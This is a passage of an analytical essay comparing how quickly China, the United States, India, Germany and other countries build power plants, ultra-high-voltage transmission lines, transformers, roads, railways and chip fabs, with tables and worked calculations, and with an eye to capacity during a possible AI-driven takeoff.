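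American history supports this explanation. The last year in which developers added more capacity than in 2025 was 2002, when investors were building gas plants because they expected demand to grow fast. Federal environmental review had existed for more than thirty years by then, so American permitting did not prevent a boom when investors expected to profit, although gas plants near existing lines and pipelines are easier to permit than a power line through several states.

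Demand alone does not explain how many power plants China builds. During the coal boom of 2014 to 2016, provinces approved plants far faster than electricity use was growing. China needs many plants each year to meet demand, but it sometimes builds more than it needs, partly because of state rules.

China also benefits from making its own equipment. It produces more than 80% of the world's solar panels and can make nearly everything in a coal plant. Competition among its factories lowers the price of new capacity. Major Chinese power companies spent 1.09 trillion yuan ($156 billion) on power plants in 2025, less than in 2024, according to Lianhe Ratings' *2026 年电力行业分析* (2026), yet wind and solar additions rose 22%. American developers depend much more on imports. The price they pay for solar panels rose 35% in the three months before new import restrictions took effect on 4 December 2026,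 Joule Post reported.

Trained crews matter most for reactors, as the delays at Flamanville and Vogtle show. Solar farms need labour that is less specialised, and a company can train installers in weeks. If AI could guide inexperienced workers through difficult welding or electrical work, the American shortage of crews might ease during a takeoff, though orders and suppliers would still take time to build up.

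Nobody has separated these causes statistically, and the small number of reactors makes that almost impossible for nuclear power. The government's power to overrule opposition cannot by itself explain China's speed, because Sanmen fell behind schedule despite it and South Korea built faster without it. State direction seems to help mainly by keeping orders steady and financing cheap, which lets companies standardise designs and keep their crews.

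### Gas plants for American data centers

Electricity demand in the United States is now rising sharply, and investors have responded. The IEA found that American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, driven by data centers and soaring turbine prices. The agency expects American spending on coal and gas plants to overtake China's in 2026 (Gabbatiss 2026, *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power than China*).

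Much of the demand comes from technology companies that build gas plants for their own data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Since the start of 2025, these companies have committed more money to new gas turbines than any country other than the United States. Amazon plans to be the main user of a proposed 7.6 GW gas plant in Texas. That plant alone would have more capacity than all the gas plants American developers expected to add in 2026.

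The spending does not mean that the United States is building more fossil capacity than China. Higher turbine prices account for part of the increase, and Chinese spending is falling because of domestic policy and because the war in Iran has made gas expensive. American companies completed only 2.7 GW of gas capacity in the first half of 2026, and Inside Climate News expects the surge in new plants to come a few years later.

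Turbine factories are the main constraint on building gas plants. Companies around the world ordered 130 GW of gas plants in 2025, the most in 25 years, and the IEA reports that demand from American data centers is leaving other countries short of turbines. A handful of manufacturers make the largest models, and they have been cautious about expanding since demand collapsed after the boom of the early 2000s. In a takeoff, American companies could skip the grid connection queue and get permits quickly, and still have to wait years for a turbine. The shortage would affect China less because it relies mainly on coal plants with domestic equipment, although its gas plants still depend heavily on foreign turbine technology.

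## Ultra-high-voltage lines, project by project

Most of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east and south. China therefore sends electricity 2,000 km or more, mainly on ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines. No other country has built such lines on a comparable scale, according to Dialogue Earth's *Done right, China's UHV grid can help phase out coal*, an article by three researchers at Global Energy Monitor.

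### Why high voltage reduces losses

Two formulas explain why engineers want such high voltages:

power = voltage × current

loss = current² × resistance

If the voltage doubles, half the current delivers the same power, and the wires lose only a quarter as much energy as heat.

Suppose a DC line carries 8 GW over 2,000 km and its wires have a total resistance of 15 ohms. A ±800 kV line has one set of wires at +800 kV and another at −800 kV, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kV.

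| | ±500 kV | ±800 kV |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 8,000 amperes | 5,000 amperes |
| Loss | 960 MW | 375 MW |
| Share of power lost | 12% | 4.7% |

Engineers could get the same low loss at ±500 kV by using about two and a half times as much metal, but they would need stronger towers or several lines side by side. Higher voltage requires taller towers, longer insulators and larger transformers, so it saves money only when a lot of power has to travel a long way.

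Ordinary grids use AC because transformers can change its voltage cheaply. A single AC line can therefore supply several cities along its route. AC works less well over long distances, since part of the current only charges and discharges the line. All generators on an AC network must also turn in step. DC avoids both problems but needs a converter station at each end, which costs billions of yuan. Engineers therefore tend to choose DC for long lines between two points and AC for regional networks. For overhead lines, DC usually becomes cheaper beyond about 600 to 800 km.

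Conventional converter stations need a strong AC grid around them, which deserts rarely have. Chinese planners have mostly solved this by building coal plants next to the wind and solar farms. A newer type, the voltage-source converter, works without a strong grid. The line from Gansu to Zhejiang uses voltage-source converters but still comes with a lot of new coal capacity. Dialogue Earth attributes this to planners' choices rather than technical necessity.

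### Eight Chinese lines

The table lists eight lines in order of construction start. For the five newest, the approval column gives the latest possible approval date, because State Grid and China Southern needed approval before starting work.

| Line | Type | Length (km) | Capacity (GW) | Cost (billion yuan) | Approval | Start | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Shanxi–Jingmen | 1,000 kV AC | 640 | 5 (since 2011) | 5.7 | August 2006 | August 2006 | January 2009 |
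| Xiangjiaba–Shanghai | ±800 kV DC | 1,907 | 6.4 | 23 | April 2007 | December 2007 | July 2010 |
| Changji–Guquan | ±1,100 kV DC | about 3,300 | 12 | 41 | December 2015 | January 2016 | September 2019 |
| Hami–Chongqing | ±800 kV DC | 2,260 | 8 | 29 | by August 2023 | August 2023 | June 2025 |
| Gansu–Zhejiang | ±800 kV DC | 2,370 | 8 | 35 | by July 2024 | July 2024 | not yet in late October 2026 |
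| Yantai–Weihai | 1,000 kV AC | 1,197 | – | – | by June 2025 | June 2025 | October 2026 |
| Tibet–Guangdong | ±800 kV DC | 2,681 | 10 | 53 | by September 2025 | September 2025 | 2029 (planned) |
| Western Inner Mongolia–Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | ±800 kV DC | 700 | 8 | 17 | by December 2025 | December 2025 | 2027 (planned) |

The details of the last two lines come from *China starts building ultra-high voltage power line from Xizang* (Xinhua, 2025) and *China begins work on ultra-high voltage transmission project* (Zheng, 2025).

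Builders have become faster. Xiangjiaba–Shanghai, the first ±800 kV line in State Grid's area, took 31 months, while the longer Hami–Chongqing line took 22. Repetition helped, as it did with reactors. State Grid has standardized its design for ±800 kV, 8 GW lines. The first project to use the standard design, from northern Shaanxi to Anhui, passed its control-system tests in 2025, according to 孙 and 李 (2025).

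The Yantai–Weihai project in Shandong took only 16 months. Xinhua's reporter 贾 (2026) writes in *烟威1000千伏特高压交流输变电工程竣工投产* that workers put up 2,124 towers, more than four a day on average, including 822 on hills and mountains and 17 in the sea. The table's 1,197 km counts each circuit separately, so the route is shorter than that. The line also stays within one province and needed no converter stations.

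Length has little effect on construction time because State Grid splits a line into sections and crews build them at the same time. One section of the Gansu–Zhejiang line is 135.6 km long and has 273 towers, most of them on sand in the Tengger Desert, according to Power Line. Terrain and new technology matter more. Nearly 90% of the Tibet–Guangdong route is in mountains, and China Southern needs equipment that works above 4,300 metres. It expects the line to take three to four years to build and to cost more than the Changji–Guquan line, which is longer and has more capacity.

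Difficult crossings can also delay an otherwise finished line. Workers on the Gansu–Zhejiang line strung the wires across the Yangtze only in late October 2026, 27 months after construction started, according to Xinhua's *Übertragungsprojekt schließt Verlegung der Leitungen mit großer Spannweite über Jangtse-Fluss ab* (2026).

### The dispute over a national AC grid

The table shows only lines that the government approved. State Grid wanted many more, and some never got past the planners.

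Liu Zhenya, who ran State Grid from 2004 to 2016, wanted to join the grids of northern, central and eastern China into one AC network with a 1,000 kV backbone. A group of senior engineers, many of them retired, fought the plan for years and wrote to the central leadership to oppose it. They argued that a fault could spread through the combined network and black out much of the country, and that DC lines and ordinary 500 kV lines would serve the same purpose for less money. Some critics also suspected that State Grid wanted a single network because that would make the company harder to break up.

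State Grid's side also had a serious technical argument. Eastern cities were coming to depend on large DC lines, and if one failed, the local grid could instantly lose 8 GW. A bigger AC network has more generators to absorb the loss.

The dispute delayed construction. The NDRC approved the first 1,000 kV line in 2006 but did not approve a second until 2011. State Grid also tried for years without success to get approval for a 1,000 kV line from Ya'an in Sichuan to Wuhan in central China.

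Early figures on use supported the critics. In 2017 the northern section of the first line carried 6.55 TWh (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 GWh), according to the NEA's *2017年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2018). That is about 15% of what a 5 GW line could carry in a year. Two other AC lines carried 6.5 and 4.0 TWh. Only the line that brings coal power from Anhui to Shanghai and its neighbours was heavily used, carrying 59 TWh. Annual energy understates the value of AC lines, because they are also meant to let neighbouring grids share power in an emergency. Even so, such low use of three lines gave little support for building a whole network of them.

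The critics won the main argument, since the government's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps the regional grids as separate AC networks that exchange power through DC links. State Grid still builds 1,000 kV lines, but only within regions.

### The lull before 2018

A second slowdown had more to do with money. No new UHV line started construction in 2017, according to the consultancy IHS Markit, and only three approved projects were waiting to start. The coal boom had left even the importing provinces with too many power plants, so they had little use for electricity from 2,000 km away. Existing lines, especially those from the north-west, carried less power than planned, and investors lost interest in new ones.

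A decade of UHV construction had not ended the waste of wind and solar power either. In 2017, grid operators still turned away 12% of potential wind output and 6% of potential solar output, according to an earlier Dialogue Earth article. Both rates had fallen since 2016.

Beijing ended the lull in September 2018, when the NEA announced that it would approve nine major transmission projects, seven of them UHV, according to Caixin Global's *China to Speed Up Construction of Ultrahigh Voltage Power Lines*. The State Council then told officials to build such lines faster as part of a wider infrastructure push. The government wanted investment as much as electricity, because China's economy was slowing and its trade war with the United States had just begun.

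Beijing has a similar motive now. In September 2026 the head of the NEA called for faster approval of major grid projects and described them as a strong driver of investment, according to Xinhua's *China to advance development of new-type power grids* (2026). The grid is one of six kinds of network that Beijing is expanding to support economic growth. His call also implies that the regulator itself considers Chinese approvals too slow.

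The line from Qinghai, a sunny province on the Tibetan plateau, to Henan in central China shows how fast the state could build after 2018. The NDRC approved it in October 2018, State Grid started work in November, and the line first carried power in July 2020. It was the world's first UHV line designed to carry only renewable electricity. However, it has never delivered more than half of the 41.2 TWh a year its designers intended.

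### How much the lines carry

The NEA publishes how much energy each UHV DC line carries. The table compares figures from its *2021年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2022) and *2023年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2024). The last column shows the energy each line carried in 2023 as a share of what it could have carried at full power all year.

| Line | Capacity (GW) | Energy in 2021 (TWh) | Energy in 2023 (TWh) | Use in 2023 |
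|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningxia–Zhejiang | 8 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 70% |
| Shanxi–Jiangsu | 8 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 67% |
| Changji–Guquan | 12 | 55.1 | 62.5 | 59% |
| Xiangjiaba–Shanghai | 6.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 48% |
| Xilinhot–Taizhou | 10 | 18.6 | 36.8 | 42% |
| Qinghai–Henan | 8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 25% |
| **All UHV DC lines** | **159** (in 2023) | **489** (17 lines) | **625** (20 lines) | **45%** |

An average of 45% is better than it sounds. State Grid expects a typical new 8 GW line to carry 36 TWh a year, according to its 2025 social responsibility report, which is 51% of the maximum. Lines that depend on rivers, wind or sunshine can't run at full power all the time because those sources vary. The busiest lines carry mostly coal power. Several lines that were half empty in 2021 filled up quickly. Xilinhot–Taizhou, which starts in Inner Mongolia, doubled its deliveries in two years as new plants opened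 at its northern end and eastern provinces ran short of power.

Qinghai–Henan has stayed far below the others for reasons that faster construction can't fix. Much of its power comes from solar farms, which produce nothing at night. Henan also bases the price of imported electricity on its own coal plants, which receive subsidies for standing ready. Qinghai's exporters must also cover a fixed transmission fee, so they find it hard to compete, according to Dialogue Earth. Henan's coal plants also adjust their output poorly when solar power rises and falls.

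Other provinces have resisted imports too. In the mid-2010s, Jiangxi was reluctant to accept hydropower from Sichuan because it preferred to build its own coal plants. Local plants bring a province jobs and taxes that would otherwise go to the exporting province. These incentives lead provinces to approve power plants quickly, but also make them less willing to import power over long lines.

Attitudes changed after the power shortages of 2021 and 2022. Chongqing, a city region of more than 30 million people, used to ration electricity to factories in hot summers. The Hami–Chongqing line now supplies up to 6 GW, a fifth of the region's peak demand, according to Xinhua's *How China's grid powers through peak summer demand* (2026). A car-parts maker that used to rush orders through before July ran more than 100 production lines at full capacity in summer 2026. State Grid reports that Zhejiang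 received 160 TWh, more than a fifth of its electricity, through five UHV projects in 2025.

Nationally, UHV lines matter less than their fame suggests. The DC lines carried 625 TWh in 2023, less than 7% of China's electricity. Most power plants, including most new ones, supply customers in their own region.

In a takeoff, China could deliver more power by using its existing lines more heavily. If the 20 lines had run at 60% of their maximum in 2023 instead of 45%, they would have delivered about 24 GW more on average, before losses. That is as much as six new 8 GW lines would carry at State Grid's usual rate. To get this increase, Beijing would have to make the receiving provinces take the power and get more batteries or power plants built at the sending end. Low rivers would also limit how much the lines from hydroelectric dams could carry. But Beijing could achieve much of the increase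 faster than it could build new lines.

### The network in 2025 and the plan for 2030

State Grid had completed 42 UHV projects by the end of 2025, 22 AC and 20 DC. China Southern operates another four DC lines, which brings the total to 46. The industry publication Global Transmission and the data company S&P Global both report that total, while Global Energy Monitor counts 45 lines with a combined capacity of about 300 GW.

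Estimates of the network's length differ more, from 52,300 km by Global Energy Monitor to over 62,000 km by Global Transmission. The most likely reason is that some figures, like the one for Yantai–Weihai, count both circuits of an AC line.

State Grid put six UHV projects into operation in 2025, started nine and received approval for 17, more than ever before. Fifteen of the 17 approvals were for AC projects, which mostly strengthen regional grids. The number of long DC lines is growing much more slowly.

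The plans for 2026 to 2030 are large:

| Measure | End of 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of UHV lines (Global Energy Monitor) | about 300 GW | over 420 GW |
| Power sent from west to east (official plan) | 340 GW | over 420 GW |
| Emergency exchange between provinces (official plan) | 80 GW | 120 GW |

Much of the increase will come from 15 new DC lines, which would add 120 GW if each had the usual capacity of 8 GW. A line from Jilin in the north-east to Beijing is planned for completion in 2029. State Grid says it will have more UHV construction under way during these five years than in the previous ten.

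Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* reports that the lines will let the grid absorb about 200 GWh of renewable electricity a year. That figure can't be right. It comes to about 13 GWh per line, which an 8 GW line at full power would carry in 100 minutes. If each line carried 36 TWh a year, the 15 lines would carry 540 TWh, 2,700 times Enerdata's figure.

The intended figure was probably 200 GW a year. In its plans for 2026 to 2030, State Grid assumes that developers in its area will add about that much wind and solar capacity annually, and a translator could easily have mistaken gigawatts per year for gigawatt-hours per year. The intended figure could also have been 200 TWh, which would be a little over a third of the electricity on the new lines.

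Fifteen lines in five years is only three a year. At State Grid's usual rate, one line delivers 4.1 GW on average, enough for four data centers that each draw a constant 1 GW. All fifteen lines would supply about 60 such data centers. Chinese developers connect far more generating capacity every year than these lines could carry, so in a takeoff it would often be quicker to build new data centers and factories near the power plants.

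The lines also depend on new plants for their power. By 2030 China expects to send the output of 315 GW of desert wind and solar farms east on UHV lines, and it currently plans to pair those farms with 104 GW of new coal capacity, according to Dialogue Earth. If the plants are late, a line that State Grid finishes on time could have little power to carry.

### The same stages abroad

To compare countries fairly, the next table shows the time each line took from its first appearance in an official plan or a developer's public proposal to full operation.

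| Line | Length (km) | Capacity (GW) | First proposal | Construction start | Full operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hami–Chongqing, China | 2,260 | 8 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 4 years |
| Raigarh–Pugalur, India | 1,765 | 6 | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 6 years |
| SuedLink, Germany | 700 | 4 | 2012 | 2023 | 2028 (planned) | 16 years |
| SunZia, United States | 885 | 3 | 2006 | 2023 | 2026 (planned) | 20 years |
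| Grain Belt Express, United States | 1,300 | 5 | 2010 | 2026 (planned) | – | over 16 years |

All five are DC lines. Construction takes two to five years everywhere, so nearly all of the difference arises before ground-breaking.

The Chinese figure is probably a little too low. Hami–Chongqing first appeared as a project to study in the national five-year plan of March 2021, but State Grid and the two regional governments must have discussed it before then. Even with two more years, the line would have taken less than half as long as SuedLink. A fairer comparison would also include Chinese failures such as the Ya'an–Wuhan line, which has no completion date.

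SunZia's developers had to satisfy several authorities that did not coordinate. The federal government approved a route in 2015, but New Mexico's regulators rejected the project in 2018. The developers then changed the route, partly to avoid a missile range. The new route required a second federal review, which ended in 2023. Native American tribes and conservation groups sued after construction started, but work continued.

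Grain Belt Express had trouble with financing as well as state approval. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy cancelled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee that the previous administration had offered the line less than a year earlier. A Chinese grid company that borrows from state banks faces little risk of this kind.

SuedLink is meant to bring wind power from northern Germany to the industrial south. Its planners wanted to finish it in 2022. After protests against tall towers, particularly in Bavaria, the German parliament decided in 2015 that such lines should run mainly underground, and the grid companies had to replan the route almost from scratch. They now expect to spend about €10 billion, around 15 times as much per gigawatt-kilometre as the Tibet–Guangdong line. Much of the extra cost comes from burying the cables.

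India's Raigarh–Pugalur line is the best evidence that a democracy can build this way. It runs from the coal region of Chhattisgarh to Tamil Nadu in the south and operates at ±800 kV, like most of the Chinese DC lines. Farmers in Tamil Nadu protested against the towers in 2018, and the pandemic interrupted work in 2020, but the line was fully operational about six years after planners proposed it.

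India managed this with several arrangements that resemble China's. A central authority plans lines between states, and the state-owned Power Grid Corporation built this one. The government can also give line builders powers under an 1885 telegraph act to put towers on private land without buying it, as long as they pay for the damage. Landowners can sue over the compensation but can rarely stop the line.

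Americans have built quickly too when a single authority was in charge. Texas has its own grid, so most of its lines need no approval from other states or the federal energy regulator. In 2008 its utility commission chose a set of new lines to connect windy western areas to the cities. Companies had built about 5,800 km of them by early 2014, enough to carry 18.5 GW of wind power. The lines used ordinary 345 kV technology, and customers across the state shared the cost of about $7 billion.

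Judging by India and Texas, the decisive advantage seems to be having one body that can choose a line's route and make customers pay for the line. China has such a body, and a democracy can have one too. In the United States, Congress would have to create one for lines between states, and an emergency such as an AI takeoff might persuade it to.

### Transformers and other equipment

American companies have to wait for gas turbines and also for transformers, which every large power plant, substation and data center needs. The biggest transformers weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build them to order, and workers wind much of the copper by hand. Only a few factories can make and test transformers that large.

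| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Large power transformer, United States, mid-2025 | 128 weeks |
| Transformer for a power plant, United States, mid-2025 | 144 weeks |
| Converter transformers for Hami–Chongqing | less than 22 months (95 weeks), if ordered after construction started |

The energy research company Wood Mackenzie estimated the American figures. The Chinese figure is an upper limit, because the transformers had to arrive before the line could open. An American utility would wait longer for one transformer than State Grid took to build the entire line, though the comparison is rough because State Grid may have ordered some transformers early.

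The United States imports most of its large transformers, but it buys few from China, the world's largest producer, because of tariffs and fears of sabotage. Manufacturers are expanding; Hitachi Energy, for example, expects to open a large transformer factory in Virginia in 2028. If a takeoff began before then, American utilities would be competing with data-center developers for the same limited supply of transformers.

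China also has to worry about equipment shortages. Its UHV transformers long depended on foreign tap changers, switches that adjust the voltage while the transformer is running. State Grid used a Chinese-made model on the Gansu-Shandong line that opened in 2025, but says it hasn't finished replacing foreign parts and materials. Fifteen new DC lines would also need more than 700 converter transformers, about 48 per line.

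Testing could also become a bottleneck. A single centre in Beijing designs the main equipment for all of State Grid's DC projects and tests their control systems on a simulated grid before the projects open. 孙 and 李 report that the centre was running at full capacity and expected to test ten projects in 2025, up to eight at the same time. Some of these were foreign or smaller. At that rate, State Grid could probably open two or three times as many DC lines a year as it plans to, but a tenfold increase would require more test facilities and more engineers who know how to use them.

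## Comparisons across countries: roads, railways and chip fabs

Five power lines are too few to show whether China usually builds faster than democracies. Researchers have also found that China built roads and railways much faster than rich democracies did, but built chip fabs slightly more slowly than Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Ninety-five roads and railways

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?*, studied 74 road and 21 rail projects that China built between 1984 and 2008 at a total cost of $52 billion. They took forecasts and results from the files of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which had lent money for the projects. They compared the projects' costs with those of 806 projects in rich democracies, and their schedules with those of 195.

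| | China | Rich democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from decision to full operation | 4.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Median time | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Average schedule overrun | 5.9% | 42.7% |
| Projects that finished late | 1 in 2 | 7 in 10 |
| Average cost overrun | 30.6% | no significant difference from China |

The time runs from the decision to build, which for the Chinese projects means the lenders' approval. It leaves out earlier planning, so the difference in lead time with planning included could be larger or smaller than 2.6 years.

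Railways take longer than roads and make up more of the democracies' schedule data, but this explains little of the gap between China and the democracies. Chinese roads took 3.9 years on average and Chinese railways 5.5. If the Chinese data had the same mix of roads and railways as the democracies' data, the Chinese average would have been about 4.5 years.

The type of railway probably matters more. The Chinese railways in the sample are all conventional lines between cities, because Ansar and colleagues had no data on urban or high-speed lines. Of the 45 American projects with schedule data, 40 were railways, and many of these were probably urban lines, which are slow to build anywhere. The researchers also couldn't adjust their cost comparison for project size or starting year, and they don't report adjusting the schedule comparison for either.

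The comparison also depends on which democracies the data cover. The schedule data include 49 Dutch, 45 American and 36 Slovenian projects, but only four from Japan and one from South Korea. They show that China built faster than Western democracies, but there are too few East Asian projects to judge whether it also built faster than democracies in that region.

### Whether the roads were worth building

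Chinese planners forecast traffic badly. About two thirds of the routes had less traffic than forecast, by 41% on average. The others exceeded their forecasts by 61%, and some were badly congested. Because these errors largely offset each other, traffic was only 5% below forecast on average.

Ansar and colleagues combined the traffic and cost figures to estimate whether each project was worth its cost:

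actual benefit-cost ratio = expected ratio × (actual traffic ÷ forecast traffic) ÷ (actual cost ÷ expected cost)

The calculation starts from an assumed benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.4. If traffic on a road is 25% below forecast and the cost is 20% above budget, the ratio falls to 0.88, so the road costs more than it is worth. By this measure, 55% of the 65 projects with enough data cost more than they were worth.

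The Economist objected in *Hunting white elephants* (2017) that this result depends heavily on the ratio of 1.4. A road's benefits arrive over decades, so the ADB's discount rate of 12% a year greatly reduces their value. At 9%, the expected ratio for one highway in Yunnan rises to about 2. If every project had that expected ratio, only 28% would fail. At 5.3%, which is closer to what the government paid to borrow, the highway's expected ratio is about 3, and if every project matched it, 8% would fail.

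The Yunnan highway also shows the danger of judging a road too early. Its initial traffic was 49% below forecast, and Ansar and colleagues saw no plausible way for it to pay off. But by 2015, according to its operator, traffic was 31% above the ADB's 1999 projection.

In *About that China infrastructure paper that is making the rounds*, Batson (2016) pointed out that all the projects had foreign lenders, so the results may reflect the lenders' procedures as much as China's. The bias could go either way, since foreign lenders may delay projects with extra requirements but may also, as Ansar and colleagues believe, choose better projects and supervise them more closely.

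Batson also rejected the paper's prediction that infrastructure was leading China into a national financial crisis, because the researchers never measured how much China spent on it. He agreed, though, that China was probably building too much. State-owned infrastructure companies earned about 2% on their assets and paid about 5% on their debts. China has since had a property slump and a serious local debt problem, but not the crisis that Ansar and colleagues predicted.

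### Speed and quality

Ansar and colleagues argue that China built quickly by giving less weight to quality, safety, the environment and the people affected. They suggest that officials and contractors gained from finishing quickly even if they neglected everything else.

The surveys of villagers support this for land, but the evidence on quality is weaker. Ansar and colleagues note that China had 18.8 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 2.9 in Britain, but road deaths also depend on vehicles, driving habits and hospitals. They did not compare the quality of the Chinese and foreign projects, so they could not test whether the faster projects were worse.

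High-speed rail, which China mostly built after the period studied, gives mixed evidence on whether building fast is dangerous. Builders finished the 1,300 km line from Beijing to Shanghai in about three years instead of the planned five. A few weeks after it opened in 2011, two high-speed trains collided on another line, near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Government investigators blamed badly designed signalling equipment that railway officials had accepted without proper checks. The government then lowered train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines. But China went on to build the world's largest high-speed network without another accident on that scale in the following decade, so fast construction did not have to be dangerous.

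The economic results also look better than those of the older projects. The World Bank (2019) estimated that the network as of 2015 earned the economy an annual return of 8%. It produced the estimate for a programme it runs with China's transport ministry, which has an interest in a good result. The first lines also connected the largest cities, so later ones have probably returned less.

High-speed rail lines in China cost $17 million to $21 million per km, about two thirds as much as elsewhere, according to World Bank figures in the trade magazine Railway Pro. Gerald Ollivier, a transport specialist at the bank, is quoted in Construction Management as explaining that the government announced a credible plan for 10,000 km of track within six to seven years, so companies could buy expensive machinery and spread its cost over many projects. His explanation is similar to the one for China's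 reactors and UHV lines.

### How long countries take to build fabs

The best comparison of fabs is *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. VerWey used an industry database to count the days from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days |
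|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |
| **World** | **682** |

China was slower than the world average. Builders in Japan took almost four months less than those in China, and South Korea and Taiwan were also faster. All three had independent courts and private land ownership for most or all of this period.

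The figures by decade are less favourable to the United States. VerWey gives no Chinese average for the 1990s, but his other Chinese figures imply about 630 days.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 630 days (14 fabs) | 747 days (75 fabs) | 675 days (95 fabs) |
| Taiwan | 610 days (27 fabs) | 703 days (30 fabs) | 642 days (27 fabs) |
| United States | 665 days (55 fabs) | – (43 fabs) | 918 days (22 fabs) |

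American builders finished fabs slightly faster in the 1990s than Chinese builders did in the 2010s, but then became much slower as they built fewer. China built nearly seven times as many fabs in the 2010s as in the 1990s, but its average construction time did not fall steadily. Fabs also became larger and more complicated, so builders may have improved even if the average stayed constant.

China does best with very large fabs, which can start processing at least 100,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips. China built 32 of these fabs in an average of 655 days, compared with 664 in South Korea and 666 in Japan. The differences are trivial, especially since South Korea and Japan built only seven each. The United States built none. Foreign companies such as Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC own most of China's large advanced fabs, so their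 experience may explain part of China's speed.

Semiconductor Digest reports more recent estimates from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs. Including permits and design, a fab takes about 20 months to build in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, and China is nearly as fast as Taiwan. Construction in the United States also costs about twice as much as in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to builders not working around the clock.

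### Recent fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and China

TSMC has built fabs in several countries, which makes it possible to compare locations while keeping the owner the same. The companies' own announcements give these dates:

| Fab | Owner | Construction start | Production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi, China (second fab) | Hua Hong | June 2023 | December 2024 | 17 |
| Nanjing, China | TSMC | July 2016 | first half of 2018 | under 24 |
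| Kumamoto, Japan | TSMC and partners | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Phoenix, United States | TSMC | April 2021 | late 2024 | about 43 |

These cases favour China more than VerWey's averages do. Some of the difference comes from using different milestones, because Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker, announced its first wafers while TSMC announced volume production. The Phoenix fab also makes the most advanced chips of the four. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for part of the delay there and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, later complained that the company had to work out about 18,000 rules with the authorities, which cost $35 million.

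None of these figures includes the time before construction, which can be long even in a country that builds quickly. The South Korean company SK Hynix announced a group of memory fabs in Yongin in February 2019 but started building the first one only in 2025, after disputes over water, electricity and land. Counting from the announcement, the first Yongin fab will take far longer than the American fab.

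### Why a finished building is not a working fab

TSMC and its partners opened the Kumamoto building in February 2024, ten months before volume production started. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so builders install clean rooms, where filters constantly remove particles from the air. A fab also needs very pure water, special gases and uninterrupted electricity.

Suppliers then bring in the machines, which the industry calls tools. A large fab can have 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 tools, according to Semiconductor Digest. Each tool has about 50 connections to pipes, cables and other equipment, so workers must make and test around 100,000 in total. VerWey notes that one advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light, arrives in 40 freight containers.

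Once the tools run, engineers still have to make them produce good chips. The yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, then:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

Larger chips have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If a new process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 26% for a chip of 6.65 square centimetres and 45% for one of 4 square centimetres. If engineers then halve the number of defects, the smaller chip's yield rises to 67%, so the fab produces about 50% more good chips without any new building or tools.

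The Chinese technology company Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in the size of its AI chips. Its 2025 model contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 model has two of about 400. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield.

### How tool controls limit Chinese chips

VerWey estimates that the building accounts for only 20% to 40% of a new fab's cost. Most of the rest pays for tools, and China cannot freely buy the best ones.

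Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print the finest patterns. According to Boyd in *Billion Dollar Heist*, the United States started pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of these machines to China. ASML has never delivered one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of many other advanced chipmaking tools to China, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023.

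Chinese fabs can still use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. Engineers print details too fine for a single step by splitting the pattern into several parts and printing them one after another. Each extra step takes machine time and can introduce defects, so the same tools produce fewer working chips.

The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors fit on the same area. SemiAnalysis took chips apart and found that the best process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's older 6 nm process, but is less mature and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest AI chips is twice as dense as SMIC's best, and expects that ratio to last until at least 2030.

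China is trying to make up for this with more fabs. It produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to a Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce (2026). SMIC's competitor Hua Hong can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, but expected to make only a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

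SMIC has also been testing a Chinese-made deep ultraviolet machine since September 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A reliable domestic machine would free SMIC from some of the foreign controls. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have more advanced lithography machines of its own before the 2030s.

The controls hinder China's production of simpler chips much less. According to McKinsey, China can now make more of the older kinds of logic chips than Taiwan or South Korea, and customers want them. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and Hua Hong 102.8%, more than its fabs' rated output. Robots, cars and power equipment need large numbers of these chips. In an industrial explosion, China could supply them much more easily than AI chips.

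### How many AI accelerators China makes

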